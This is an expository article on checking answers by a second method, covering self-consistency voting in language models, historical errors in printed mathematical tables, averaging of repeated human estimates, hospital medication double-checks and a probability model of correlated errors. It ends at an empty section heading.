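# Cross-checking answers by different methods in machine reasoning

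## What it means to check an answer by a second method

Cross-checking means solving a problem by at least two different methods and comparing the answers. A method is the whole route from problem to answer, including the representation, which is the form in which the solver writes the problem down, such as prose, equations, a computer program or logical formulas. People cross-check sums and bills, and researchers now build AI systems that do something similar, because one system can often solve a problem in ordinary language and then solve it again as a program or a set of logical statements. Matching answers are some evidence that both are right, but the evidence is weaker if the two methods could have gone wrong together.

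### A worked example

Long multiplication finds 48 × 52 by adding 48 × 50 = 2,400 and 48 × 2 = 96, which gives 2,496. A second method uses the fact that 48 and 52 are equally far from 50, so the product is (50 − 2)(50 + 2) = 50² − 2² = 2,500 − 4 = 2,496. The two calculations share almost no steps. Someone who drops a carry in the long multiplication is unlikely to also make a mistake in the second method that gives the same wrong number, so the agreement is some evidence that 2,496 is correct.

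Casting out nines is a quicker check, which the Indian mathematician Aryabhata II described around the year 950. It reduces each number to a single digit by repeatedly adding its digits. To check that 48 × 52 = 2,496, we reduce 48 to 12 and then 3, and 52 to 7. Multiplying 3 by 7 gives 21, which reduces to 3. The digits of 2,496 also add up to 21, which reduces to 3, so the answer passes. This works because every power of ten leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 9, so a number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder.

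For the same reason, the test misses every error that only changes the order of the digits. Someone who worked out the right product but wrote it down as 2,946 would pass. On average, the test lets through about one wrong result in nine. A full second solution by the difference of squares would show that 2,946 is wrong.

Neither check helps with a misread question. Suppose the exercise asked for 48 × 25, which is 1,200, but the person doing it read 25 as 52. Long multiplication and the difference of squares would both give 2,496, and that answer would also pass casting out nines. This is a shared error, which means that two or more methods or solvers reach the same wrong answer. Only rereading the exercise would reveal it.

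### Five activities that pass for checking

"Checking" can mean several activities, which fail in different ways. The simplest is to repeat the same method. Doing the long multiplication again will probably catch a lapse of attention, but a person who believes that 8 × 5 is 45 will repeat the mistake. A different method can avoid this error, since the difference of squares doesn't use 8 × 5.

Handing the sum to a colleague changes the solver, meaning whoever or whatever produces the answer, but not necessarily the method. The colleague may have learned the same long multiplication from the same textbook, and may misread the same smudged digit in the exercise. One person can also use two methods, so it helps to distinguish a change of solver from a change of method when judging how much evidence matching answers provide.

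Verifying a finished solution differs from solving the problem. The verifier checks the existing working, for example by reading it line by line or by casting out nines, and may never produce a second answer to compare. Verification can be quicker than solving the problem again, and it can identify the line where an error occurred. But a verifier who looks only at the working also adopts the solver's interpretation of the question, including any mistake in it.

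Switching to another method when the first gets stuck doesn't check an answer, because only one method produces one. For example, someone who tries the difference of squares on 48 × 53 finds that the midpoint is 50.5, decides that this is no easier, and goes back to long multiplication. Minsky (2005), in *The Emotion Machine*, a book about how minds work, emphasized this kind of resourcefulness. If you have several ways to represent a thing, he wrote, "when one method fails, you can switch to another". His main example is judging distance. People use an object's apparent size, the way it overlaps other objects, the difference between the images in their two eyes, the focus of the lens and many other cues. Each cue fails in some situations. Focus works only at close range, and apparent size can mislead when an object is unusually large or small. People could also use these methods for cross-checking,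 but they would have to run at least two of them to the end and compare the results.

### How a language model solves a problem

A language model is a computer system that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, explain. Given "So long and thanks for", the model in their illustration assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", and smaller amounts to other words. To write, the system picks a word, adds it to the text, and predicts again. (Strictly, models work with tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words.)

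Sampling means picking each word at random according to those probabilities. Always taking the most probable word instead produces the same text every time for the same input. A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, lowering it from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of the word "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and lowering it to 0.1 raises the probability to 0.95. Because of sampling, a model given the same question twice can produce two different solutions, sometimes with different answers.

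A chain-of-thought is a solution that the model writes out step by step in ordinary language. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got models to do this by putting a few worked examples before the question. In one of their problems, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When asked for only the answer, the model gave 27. When it wrote out the steps, it reached 3, added 6, and gave the correct answer, 9. However, a correct answer does not guarantee correct steps. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains that ended in the right answer and found two that had reached it by coincidence.

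In a program-of-thought, the model writes its solution as a program, and a computer runs the program to get the answer. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) introduced the term in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, because language models reason passably in words but are bad at long calculations. A model that gets each addition right 90% of the time has less than a 1% chance of getting 50 in a row right. With a program, the model can write the repeated addition in a few lines and leave the adding to the computer, though it can still write the wrong program.

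A symbolic solver is a program that derives answers from formal statements by fixed rules. Given that all cats are mammals and that Tom is a cat, it can always derive that Tom is a mammal. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of systems that join neural networks to such tools, lists theorem provers, planners and constraint solvers among the types in use. Unlike an ordinary program, which spells out the steps of a calculation, a symbolic solver typically receives the facts and the goal and finds the steps itself. The two can overlap, since some of the programs in Chen and colleagues' work call a Python library that solves equations.

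Before a symbolic solver can work on a problem, the problem has to be translated into the solver's language, a step called formalization. *Logic-LM* (2023) presents a system in which a language model does the translating, a solver derives the answer, and a third component turns the result back into ordinary language. The derivation is faithful to the problem only if the translation is correct. For example, a solver that receives 48 × 52 instead of 48 × 25 will return 2,496 without making any mistake in its own steps.

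Self-consistency puts the same question to one model many times and takes the most common final answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced this method. Wang and colleagues conjectured that correct solutions tend to reach the same answer even when their steps differ, while faulty ones tend to reach different answers. With 40 samples per question, voting raised the score of PaLM 540B, a large Google model of the time, from 56.5% to 74.4% on a set of grade-school word problems. They called the method a "self-ensemble" because it needed no further training and no second model.

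### More attempts, or another method?

Voting over samples is easy to set up, so a second method has to offer something the vote lacks. When does it add reliability that more attempts with the first method do not?

Whether self-consistency checks an answer by a second method depends on how different the sampled solutions are. Wang and colleagues compared self-consistency to a person who reaches one answer by several ways of thinking, and sometimes the comparison is fair. A model might multiply 48 by 52 the long way in one sample and use the difference of squares in the next, but nothing requires it to. Saparkhan, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples*, observed that repeated samples often differ in little more than wording, even at a high temperature.

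Their remedy was to sample some solutions in prose and some as programs, which also raised accuracy in their tests. Their example is a question about waiting for a bus. The prose solution relies on the fact that the bus always comes at the same number of minutes past the hour, and does the subtraction in words. The program converts every time into minutes past midnight, divides the time since the first bus by the interval between buses, and takes the remainder. The prose solution can contain an arithmetic slip, such as 53 − 35 = 8, that the program will not make, but the program may divide where it should have taken the remainder. A match between the two therefore rules out more errors than a match between two prose solutions would, though presumably a misunderstanding of the timetable would affect both.

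Wrong answers to the same problem sometimes agree. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two sizes of Qwen3, a model that can answer with or without writing out long reasoning first. Switching the reasoning on leaves the rest of the model unchanged, so the comparison is unusually clean. In all ten comparisons, across five sets of problems, reasoning made two wrong answers to the same problem more likely to match. For the smaller model on competition mathematics, the probability of a match rose from 0.38 to 0.51. When enough wrong answers match, a majority vote can confirm the error.

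The practical damage was smaller than this might suggest, because reasoning also made the model wrong less often. The share of problems on which fewer than half of its samples were correct fell by a factor of about 2.7. Voting still helped Althoubi's reasoning models. However, agreement among all the samples is weaker evidence that the answer is right.

Sampling more solutions eventually stops helping. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) found that voting levelled off at around 128 solutions on competition mathematics with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, though the plateau may well differ for other models. The paper mainly compared using computing power to generate more solutions with using it to verify existing ones. The verifier was a version of the same model with extra training, which wrote a critique of each solution and ended with a yes or a no. With equal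 computing power, voting did better at first. Verification needed eight times as much to match it, and with a great deal more it did better by 3.8%. A good verifier can pick out a correct solution that appears only once, which a vote would discard.

Using a different model does not guarantee an independent check, because both models may make the same mistake. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, on a test of Colombian law, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and that a vote among 15 models scored below the best single model.

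*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison between repeating a question and changing how it is presented. Three models that can read images answered a set of questions about charts. In one condition, each model saw the same chart eight times, with some randomness in its answers. In the other, it saw the same data drawn in eight different styles, which changes the representation but not the correct answer. For all three models, redrawing the chart produced more accurate combined answers than repeating it, and made agreement a better guide to which of them were right. Agreement was still an imperfect guide because, as Khanbayov and Kurban explain, it measures how concentrated a model's answers are, and a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

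Among the style features they varied, the plotting library (the software that draws the chart) shifted answers more than twice as much as any other. A system that varied colours, fonts and gridlines but always used the same library would have missed the biggest source of disagreement.

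## How people check their own answers, and how well it works

Until electronic machines took over the work, a computer was a person who calculated for a living, and the usual way to check a calculation was to give it to a second person. Navigators, surveyors, astronomers and insurers depended on printed tables of logarithms, sines and star positions that these people worked out by hand. The tables contained many mistakes. In *The Calculating Engine*, Lardner (1834) picked forty of the tables at random from one private library and counted more than 3,700 errors that the publishers had already acknowledged in lists of corrections.

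Lardner's article, which Project Gutenberg lists under Charles Babbage's name, explained Babbage's plan for a machine that would calculate and print tables. Lardner wanted the machine built, so he had a reason to emphasize the failures of human checking. But he named the people and the tables, and his cases are unusually clear examples of shared error.

### Separate computers, one wrong number

During the French Republic, Gaspard de Prony directed a project to produce new logarithmic and trigonometric tables. About half a dozen leading mathematicians chose the formulas, eight or ten more turned the formulas into starting numbers, and nearly a hundred human computers did the remaining arithmetic. Lardner remarked that the computers who made the fewest mistakes understood nothing beyond addition. At least two people worked out each number separately, and the team accepted it when their results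 matched.

Lardner considered separate calculation the surest check on this kind of work, and "still more decisive" if the human computers used different methods. But he also reported that computers working separately often made the same mistake. Prony had many times received the same wrong number from three or more people who had worked independently. Lardner didn't say what share of the numbers this affected. The tables filled seventeen large volumes, so "many times" could still be a small fraction.

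His most detailed case concerns a star called χ Cephei. Two people separately calculated its position for the Astronomical Society's star catalogue. Their figures for its right ascension, the sky's version of longitude, agreed to the last digit but were wrong. Stratford, who ran the official *Nautical Almanac*, examined the catalogue carefully and missed the error. Then the astronomer Francis Baily noticed that something didn't fit and recalculated the position himself, but got the same wrong number. He found the slip only by accident, while going through his own working again.

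Lardner didn't say what the slip was, but all three calculators presumably used the same formulas, and one step must have made that slip easy to make. If so, the case involves different people using the same method, so it doesn't test Lardner's other claim, that different methods make a stronger check. He also gave no example of people who used different methods and still agreed on a wrong number. The claim is plausible, because a different method may avoid the error-prone step.

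### Errors that travelled by copying

Another popular check was to compare tables by different authors. People assumed that where two tables agreed, both must be right, since two human computers would rarely make the same mistake.

This assumption failed when the national survey of Ireland needed accurate logarithms. A comparison found six errors shared by several apparently independent tables. A wider search found the same six in thirteen sets of tables published in London between 1633 and 1822, and in others from Paris, Gouda, Avignon, Berlin and Florence. The Royal Society owned a set printed in Chinese characters that cited no source and had the same six errors. Lardner concluded that they all came, directly or indirectly, from the logarithms that Vlacq published at Gouda in 1628.

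One of the six probably began as an accident at the printing press. Two neighbouring logarithms in Vlacq's book should have ended in 35475 and 10836. According to Lardner's reconstruction, the inking tool pulled out two loose pieces of type, a 4 and an 8, and the printers put each back in the other's place. The numbers then ended in 35875 and 10436. Many later tables gave seven decimal places instead of ten, so their authors rounded off the last three digits, including the misprinted one. The false 8 made them round the first number up, so it ended in 6 instead of 5, and the false 4 made them round the second down, so it ended in 0 instead of 1. Lardner counted sixteen sets of tables with these wrong endings.

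Someone who calculated those logarithms afresh would be unlikely to get both endings wrong in this way, so the errors are good evidence of copying. A dozen tables copied from Vlacq all repeat one calculation, so their agreement is no further evidence that Vlacq was right. A single new calculation can expose this kind of error, and so can finding out where each table came from.

Neither remedy would have caught the χ Cephei error. Nobody had copied anything, so tracing the history of the figures would have revealed no problem, and Baily's new calculation reproduced the error. People made the same mistake independently because something about the task led them into it. Knight and Leveson later found similar coincidences among programmers who had written their programs separately.

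Comparing tables was still useful because it caught copying and printing errors. Before Babbage published his own logarithms, his readers compared the proofs number by number with the tables of Callet, Hutton and Vega, then with Vega and Callet again and part of Briggs. After the printer had made the metal plates, they compared the results with Vega, Gardner and Taylor, and a new set of readers then compared them with Taylor again. The sheets read just before the plates were made still contained 32 errors, and the plates contained another eight. Comparison is good at finding typesetting errors because two books rarely contain the same one, but it can't find an error that all the books share.

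### Somewhere else to go

Minsky (2000) wanted several methods for a different reason. In *Commonsense-Based Interfaces*, an article about why computers lack common sense, he argued that a person who understands something in only one way hardly understands it at all, because "when something goes wrong, you'll have nowhere to go". He thought a typical program has one way of dealing with its problem and gets stuck if that way fails, whereas a person will look for another approach or change the subject. He blamed programmers' habit of searching for the best representation of a problem and then writing a program that can use only that one.

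A few spare methods may not be enough. In Minsky's later discussion of distance cues, an imaginary student asks why anyone needs so many when two or three would do. Minsky answers that people judge distances hundreds of times in almost every waking minute and very rarely fall down the stairs, even though cues are often unavailable. Many people can't focus their eyes at all, and quite a few can't compare the images from the two eyes. Haze and surface texture are often missing, and some cues work only on level ground.

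This is still mainly an argument for switching between representations. Minsky said people can't simply use every representation at once because many mental processes compete for the same resources. He proposed that the brain links the matching parts of different representations, so that a person can change from one to another without starting over. He called such a linked set a panalogy. For example, someone can think of a chair as a structure, in which the legs hold up the seat, or as a source of comfort, in which the legs raise the sitter to a relaxing height. Linking the two ideas of "legs" makes switching quick, but the scheme doesn't include a way to compare one result with another.

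Comparison also has a less direct role in Minsky's account. In the 2000 article, he wrote that people need "negative expertise", which includes knowing how to recognize when a method is starting to fail. Someone who judges distance by haze can easily notice when there is none. It is harder to notice that apparent size is misleading when a toy car on a nearby wall looks like a real car far away. If the toy also hides part of a tree that is known to be close, the two cues conflict, which reveals the mistake. So people may sometimes have to compare methods to know when to switch. Minsky offered this as a theory of the mind, without experiments to test it, so it remains possible that people avoid the stairs mostly because one or two cues are good enough.

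### Asking oneself twice

Psychologists have measured how much one person gains from a second attempt at a question, usually one with a numerical answer. Participants give two estimates at different times, and the researchers average them. Averaging differs from cross-checking, which uses agreement between answers to decide whether to trust them, but both help only to the extent that the second attempt's errors differ from the first's.

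Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, illustrated the effect of averaging two estimates using a true value of 100. If the estimates are 110 and 120, their average is 115, an error of 15, which is also the average error from picking one of the two at random. If the estimates are 110 and 80, their average is 95, and the error falls to 5. The error falls because the two estimates lie on opposite sides of the truth, which is called bracketing.

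Averaging two estimates can help even when the second is a good deal worse than the first. If the true value is 100 and the first estimate is 110, any second estimate between 70 and 110 makes the average more accurate than the first estimate alone. A second estimate below 100 can be off by almost three times as much as the first and still help, while one above 100 helps only if it is closer to the truth than the first.

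Vul and Pashler (2008) asked people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. Without warning, they then asked for a second, different guess, from some people immediately and from others three weeks later. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, repeated the experiment with students in Leuven. They registered their plan and analysis in advance, which makes it harder to pick a flattering result afterwards. The table gives the average squared error of the guesses, so lower numbers are better.

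| Experiment | First guess | Second guess | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler, second guess at once | 555 | 638 | 508 |
| Vul and Pashler, three weeks later | 542 | 610 | 447 |
| Steegen and colleagues, second guess at once | 589 | 615 | 541 |
| Steegen and colleagues, three weeks later | 517 | 589 | 467 |

In every row, the average is more accurate than either guess, even though the second guess is worse than the first. The effect seems real but small. When the Leuven students made their second guess immediately, averaging reduced the squared error by about 8%, which corresponds to an error of roughly 23 percentage points instead of 24.

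Steegen and colleagues called the evidence mixed on whether it helps to wait three weeks before making a second guess. The delay ought to help because people who have forgotten their first answer are freer to make a different mistake. In the original experiment, the gain over the first guess was about twice as large after the delay. The replication found almost no difference, with a gain of 50 after three weeks and 48 without the wait. When the gain was measured against the second guess instead, the delay made a significant difference in the replication but not in the original.

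### Trying to think differently

An instruction may make a second attempt more independent, even if time doesn't reliably do so. Herzog and Hertwig had 101 students in Basel estimate the dates of 40 historical events. Half of them then had to assume that their first answer was wrong, think of reasons why, and use those reasons to make a new estimate. The others were just asked to estimate again. On Herzog and Hertwig's measure, averaging each person's two estimates reduced the error by 4.1% in the group given the instruction and by only 0.3% in the other group. The two estimates fell on either side of the true date 13.6% of the time with the instruction and 7.9% without it.

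White and Antonakis (2013), in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, reanalysed the same data and found no advantage. People who simply tried again gave exactly the same answer 20% of the time, compared with less than 1% for people who had to argue against themselves, and an identical answer leaves the average unchanged. Herzog and Hertwig had calculated the improvement for every question and then taken each person's median, the middle value. Someone who improves 17 of 40 answers, worsens 15 and leaves eight unchanged gets a median of zero, however large the improvements are.

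White and Antonakis instead compared each person's median error before and after averaging. In both groups the error fell by 5.1 years, from about 131 to about 126. Herzog and Hertwig (2013), in *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, replied that people's reluctance to change their minds is a psychological fact and that a measure may reasonably reflect it, but conceded that the advantage of this instruction depends on how accuracy is measured. The reanalysis seems more relevant for someone who just wants a more accurate date, and it suggests that answering again works as well as arguing with oneself.

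Arguing against an answer is also a rather weak change of method, since the person may still think about the problem in much the same way. In *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, Gomilsek, Hoffrage and Marewski (2024) tried something closer to a real second method. Their 285 participants estimated facts about ten mammals, such as how long a red fox lives or how much a tiger's brain weighs. Some participants then thought of two similar animals they knew well, estimated the figure for each, and based their second estimate on those figures. Others assumed that their first answer was wrong, as in Basel, and a control group just answered again. Half of each group saw their first estimates on the screen.

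Averaging helped a little in all six cases. The average was closer to the truth than the first estimate on 52.1% to 54.3% of the questions, where 50% would mean no benefit. The three strategies did not differ significantly on this measure.

The similar-animals strategy looked better when judged by the size of the errors, at least at first. Averaging with this strategy reduced the error by 2.6% for people who could see their first estimates and by 3.9% for those who could not. This was significantly better than answering again, but not significantly better than arguing against the first answer. Gomilsek and colleagues then applied the trimming that Herzog and Hertwig had used, which drops the fifth of participants with the highest scores and the fifth with the lowest. After trimming, arguing against the first answer did better, with reductions of 1.6% and 1.4%, compared with 0.3% and 1.0%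 for similar animals.

Trimming had this effect because the strategy helped a minority of people. For most participants who thought of similar animals, the median improvement was exactly zero, and among the rest there were more winners than losers. Trimming removed many of the winners. It seems fair to say that a new route to the answer helped some people noticeably and most people hardly at all. (A software fault also forced Gomilsek and colleagues to discard every estimate of body weight, which left 40 questions out of 50.)

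Hiding the first answer made the second one more independent. The two estimates fell on opposite sides of the true value for 12% to 20% of the questions when participants couldn't see their first estimate, and for 7% to 13% when they could. Accuracy didn't improve significantly, but the difference shows how easily people stay close to an answer they can see.

### A second person helps more

In both the Basel and the animal experiments, people would have done better to ask someone else. Herzog and Hertwig found that averaging a first estimate with another participant's reduced the error by 7.1%, compared with 4.1% when people argued with themselves. Gomilsek and colleagues found that a stranger's first estimate came closer to the truth about 50% of the time and the person's own second estimate about 43%, with ties in the remaining cases.

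Winkler and Clemen (2004), in *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods*, studied people assessing correlations. They averaged assessments from several experts, from several methods used by one expert, or both. Adding methods or experts improved accuracy, with each addition helping less than the one before, but the gains from adding experts were generally much greater.

These experiments are evidence against the idea that one person can replace a colleague by changing method. People bring their own knowledge and misconceptions to every method they use, and another person's are at least partly different. But the result may not hold for every kind of problem. Estimating a date or a brain weight relies on half-remembered facts, and a second method often relies on the same ones. The two ways of multiplying 48 by 52 shared almost no steps, so we can learn little from these experiments about calculations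 of that kind.

Trying again also did little to improve people's sense of their own accuracy. Gomilsek and colleagues asked people to give a range around each estimate that should contain the truth 90% of the time. On both attempts, the ranges contained it about a third of the time or less. Participants suspected that their ranges fell short of 90%, but guessed that the ranges contained the truth 62% of the time.

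### Second checks in hospitals

Hospitals require a second nurse to confirm details such as the patient, the drug and the dose before the first nurse gives certain medicines. The check is independent if the second nurse reaches a conclusion without hearing the first nurse's. It is "primed" if the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for instance by saying "this is 5 milligrams, right?"

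For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), Westbrook, Li and colleagues had observers watch 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards of a children's hospital. A reviewer who didn't know which doses had been double-checked then looked for errors by comparing the observations with the patients' records. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses completed one for about 93% of these, but only 36 checks, or 1%, were independent, and nearly all the others were primed.

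Where the policy required a double-check, doses that received one were not significantly less likely to involve an error. The odds of an error were an estimated 11% lower, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 21% higher, so a modest benefit is still possible. There were only 36 independent checks, far too few to judge whether independent checks work.

Nurses could choose whether to double-check the other 1,577 doses, and they did so for about a quarter of them. The odds of an error were 29% lower with a double-check, and the errors that did occur tended to be less serious. Nurses may pay more attention to a check they have chosen to make. They may also have chosen to double-check in situations that differed in other ways, or the nurses who double-checked may have been more careful in general. Because the checks weren't assigned at random, the data can't be used to distinguish between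 these explanations.

Older evidence suggests that double-checking medicines has a small benefit at best. The survey article *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. That is roughly one error fewer for every 1,200 medicines, and the researchers who found the difference doubted that it mattered clinically. Double-checking also takes time. Westbrook and colleagues measured an average of 6.4 minutes per double-check, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

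Simulations show in more detail how checks fail. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* (2019), researchers observed 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double-check, and all of them reached the patient. In 14 of these cases, the two nurses checked the incorrect step but missed the error. *Opioid Room of Horrors* (2025) describes an exercise in which staff had to find planted hazards while preparing an opioid. They dealt with a median of six of the eight hazards but performed a median of only one of the seven items in the double-check. Fewer than half checked the dose, which was the item checked most often.

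Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, reviewed 14 studies of why nurses skip or weaken these checks. The reasons included interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms, the lack of a free colleague, and the belief that a particular medicine was low-risk. Other research they cite suggests that each nurse may rely on the other to be careful, and that a junior nurse may hesitate to question a senior one. Hospitals also tend to record that a second check took place, but not whether it was independent. Training, reminders and barcode systems increased the number of checks in some studies, though Zhao and colleagues considered the evaluations limited and inconsistent.

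### Whether people cross-check by habit

One explanation for why people's mistakes so rarely end in disaster is that people cross-check all the time, often without noticing. Someone crossing a road sees a car, hears it and remembers how cars behave, and would probably slow down if these conflicted. This seems plausible for perception, where cross-checking would require several cues to the same fact, and Minsky lists many for distance. But his list doesn't show how often people compare the cues, or how many accidents this prevents.

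In deliberate reasoning, people seem to have only a weak habit of checking an answer by a different method. In *How to Solve It* (1945), the mathematician George Pólya advised students to look back at a finished solution and ask whether they could derive the result differently. He gave this advice because he had observed that even fairly good students tend to write down the answer, close the book and move on. This is a teacher's impression, not a measurement, but it agrees with the experiments and the hospital observations. People given a free choice in the animal experiment mostly stayed at or near their first estimates. The nurses left about three quarters of the optional doses without a double-check, and when the rules required a second opinion, they nearly always gave it after hearing the first.

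Cross-checking may still contribute to human reliability. Nurses give most medicines correctly whether or not anyone checks, but a nurse may still compare several sources when something looks odd. Baily did roughly the same with χ Cephei. No rule required him to recalculate its position, and his first attempt failed, but he kept going because the published position conflicted with something else he knew.

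## Why agreement is evidence, and how shared errors weaken it

Agreement between two answers is evidence that they are correct, because correct answers always match, which is only sometimes true of wrong ones. It is not proof, since the two people who calculated the position of χ Cephei agreed on a wrong figure.

### The chance that an agreed answer is right

Suppose that every problem has one correct answer, which method A finds with probability a and method B with probability b. When both methods are wrong, they give the same wrong answer with probability s. Suppose also that the methods fail independently, so A's failure on a problem doesn't change the probability that B fails.

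The methods can agree in two ways. They are both right with probability ab. They are both wrong with probability (1 − a)(1 − b), and in a fraction s of those cases their wrong answers match. The chance that an agreed answer is right is the first of these divided by the total:

ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)s)

If two methods are each independently right 80% of the time, both are right on 64% of problems and both are wrong on 4%. If their wrong answers match 10% of the time when both are wrong (s = 0.1), they agree on a wrong answer for only 0.4% of problems, and an agreed answer is right 0.64 / 0.644 = 99.4% of the time. If their wrong answers match 80% of the time (s = 0.8), an agreed answer is right 0.64 / 0.672 = 95.2% of the time. Both figures are well above the 80% accuracy of either method alone.

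Odds can be easier to think about. The odds that method A alone is right are 4 to 1, and a match with B multiplies them by b / ((1 − b)s). With b = 0.8 and s = 0.1, that factor is 40, so the odds become 160 to 1.

We can use the same factor to judge when a weak second method is worth having. Suppose B is right only 30% of the time. If s = 0.1, a match with B still multiplies the odds that A is right by about 4.3, which raises the chance from 80% to 94.5%. But if s = 0.8, a match lowers the chance from 80% to 68%, because B agrees with a right answer from A 30% of the time and with a wrong one 56% of the time. Agreement is then evidence against A's answer. This could happen on a test with one very tempting wrong option.

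### Errors that fall on the same problems

Different methods rarely fail independently, though it is convenient to assume they do. Error correlation measures how much two methods tend to fail on the same problems, from 0 (unrelated failures) to 1 (identical failures). For two methods that are each right 80% of the time, a correlation of 0.5 adds 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.08 to the chance that both are right and the same amount to the chance that both are wrong, so cases where only one is right become rarer.

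| Error correlation | Both right | Both wrong | Agreed answer right, s = 0.1 | Agreed answer right, s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 4% | 99.4% | 95.2% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 12% | 98.4% | 88.2% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 97.6% | 83.3% |

Correlation does limited damage when wrong answers scatter, because methods that fail together then usually disagree, which shows that at least one is wrong. It does much more damage when wrong answers tend to match. If the correlation and s are both 1, the methods always agree and the agreed answer is right 80% of the time, so the second method adds nothing.

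A high rate of agreement therefore doesn't show that a check is good. With s = 0.8, the independent methods agree on 67% of problems and the methods with a correlation of 0.5 agree on 82%, but agreement between the correlated methods is weaker evidence that the answer is right.

### Why the form of the answer matters

The value of s depends partly on how many wrong answers a question has. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so s is always 1. If wrong answers were spread evenly, s would be 1/3 on a question with four options and about 1/1,000 on one whose answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

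Wrong answers to multiple-choice questions are rarely spread evenly across the options. Test writers choose wrong options that will attract people who make a particular mistake. Different mistakes can also lead to the same choice, because a solver who calculates a value that isn't listed may pick the nearest one. This may help explain why the models tested on Colombian law so often picked the same wrong option.

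Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, measured how often a panel of language models from four developers unanimously agreed on a wrong answer. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition with whole-number answers, the panel's most common answer was right 43% of the time, and the models never all agreed on a wrong one. On MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test with ten options per question, the most common answer was right 46% of the time, but the models all agreed on a wrong one for 14.3% of questions. The AIME has only 30 problems, but at the MMLU-Pro rate the models would have all agreed on a wrong answer for about four of them.

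Liu attributes this to the ten fixed options, which force wrong answers to coincide. That can't fully explain it, because on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with only four options, the models were unanimously wrong just 3% of the time. Some questions presumably have a more tempting wrong option than others.

Mistakes in numerical problems can produce different wrong answers, but they don't always. Althoubi's smaller model often repeated a wrong answer in competition mathematics, and three people reached the same wrong figure for χ Cephei.

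### Why two attempts by one method fail together

Solvers can make correlated errors without copying or talking to each other. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explained how this happens. Eckhardt and Lee worked at NASA, where engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having separate teams write programs to the same specification and combining the programs' outputs by vote. The standard calculation for hardware assumes that components fail independently, and engineers were tempted to use it for software too.

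Eckhardt and Lee assumed that some inputs are harder than others. For each input x, they defined θ(x) as the proportion of all the programs people might write that would fail on it. If two teams work separately, their programs amount to two random draws from that population, and both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance of a joint failure is:

mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

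The first term on the right is the probability that both programs fail if their failures are independent. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. So whenever difficulty varies, two programs fail together more often than this, even if the teams never communicate.

They illustrated this with two similar coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins, each lands tails half the time. But both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, instead of the 0.25 expected if the tosses were independent, because a tail on one coin makes the second condition more likely, and therefore a tail on the other coin too.

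Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, made the same point with an aircraft example. If one flight-control program fails, the input was probably a difficult one, such as a landing in severe wind shear, so a second program is more likely to fail on it too.

The effect can be very large for programs that seldom fail. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, gave an example with five possible inputs. One input makes up 99% of use, and every program handles it correctly. On each of the other four, between 10% and 70% of programs fail. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together 0.0034% of the time, but they do so 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often.

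Low failure rates therefore don't imply independence. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, an average program failed twice in 10,000 uses, and the target was less than one failure in a billion. If failures were independent, a vote among five programs would have been enough, but it took seventeen. Eckhardt and Lee had to make up the distribution of difficulty because nobody had measured one. Later experiments found more joint failures than would be expected under independence. In one experiment on AI-written programs, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, counted 429 joint failures, compared with about 115 expected under independence.

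Eckhardt and Lee's model closely fits repeated sampling from a language model. For any one problem, the samples are separate random draws from the same distribution, as Eckhardt and Lee assumed programs were. The samples still tend to fail together across a set of problems, because some problems are harder for the language model than others.

The correlation of 0.5 in the table could arise if a method never fails on two thirds of problems and fails 60% of the time on the rest. Its overall failure rate is then 20%, and two attempts both fail on 1/3 × 0.6² = 12% of problems, as in the table's second row. With s = 0.8, an agreed answer is right 88.2% of the time on average, but it is always right on the easy problems and right only 36% of the time on the hard ones. Someone who can't tell which problems are hard will trust agreement equally on both.

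More attempts can even make a vote worse. If 60% of programs fail on some input, a majority of three fails on it 65% of the time, and adding programs raises the figure towards 100%. Eckhardt and Lee treated any majority of failures as a failure of the whole system. With self-consistency, however, a correct answer can win with only 40% of the samples if the wrong answers differ enough from one another.

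### Why a different method can do better

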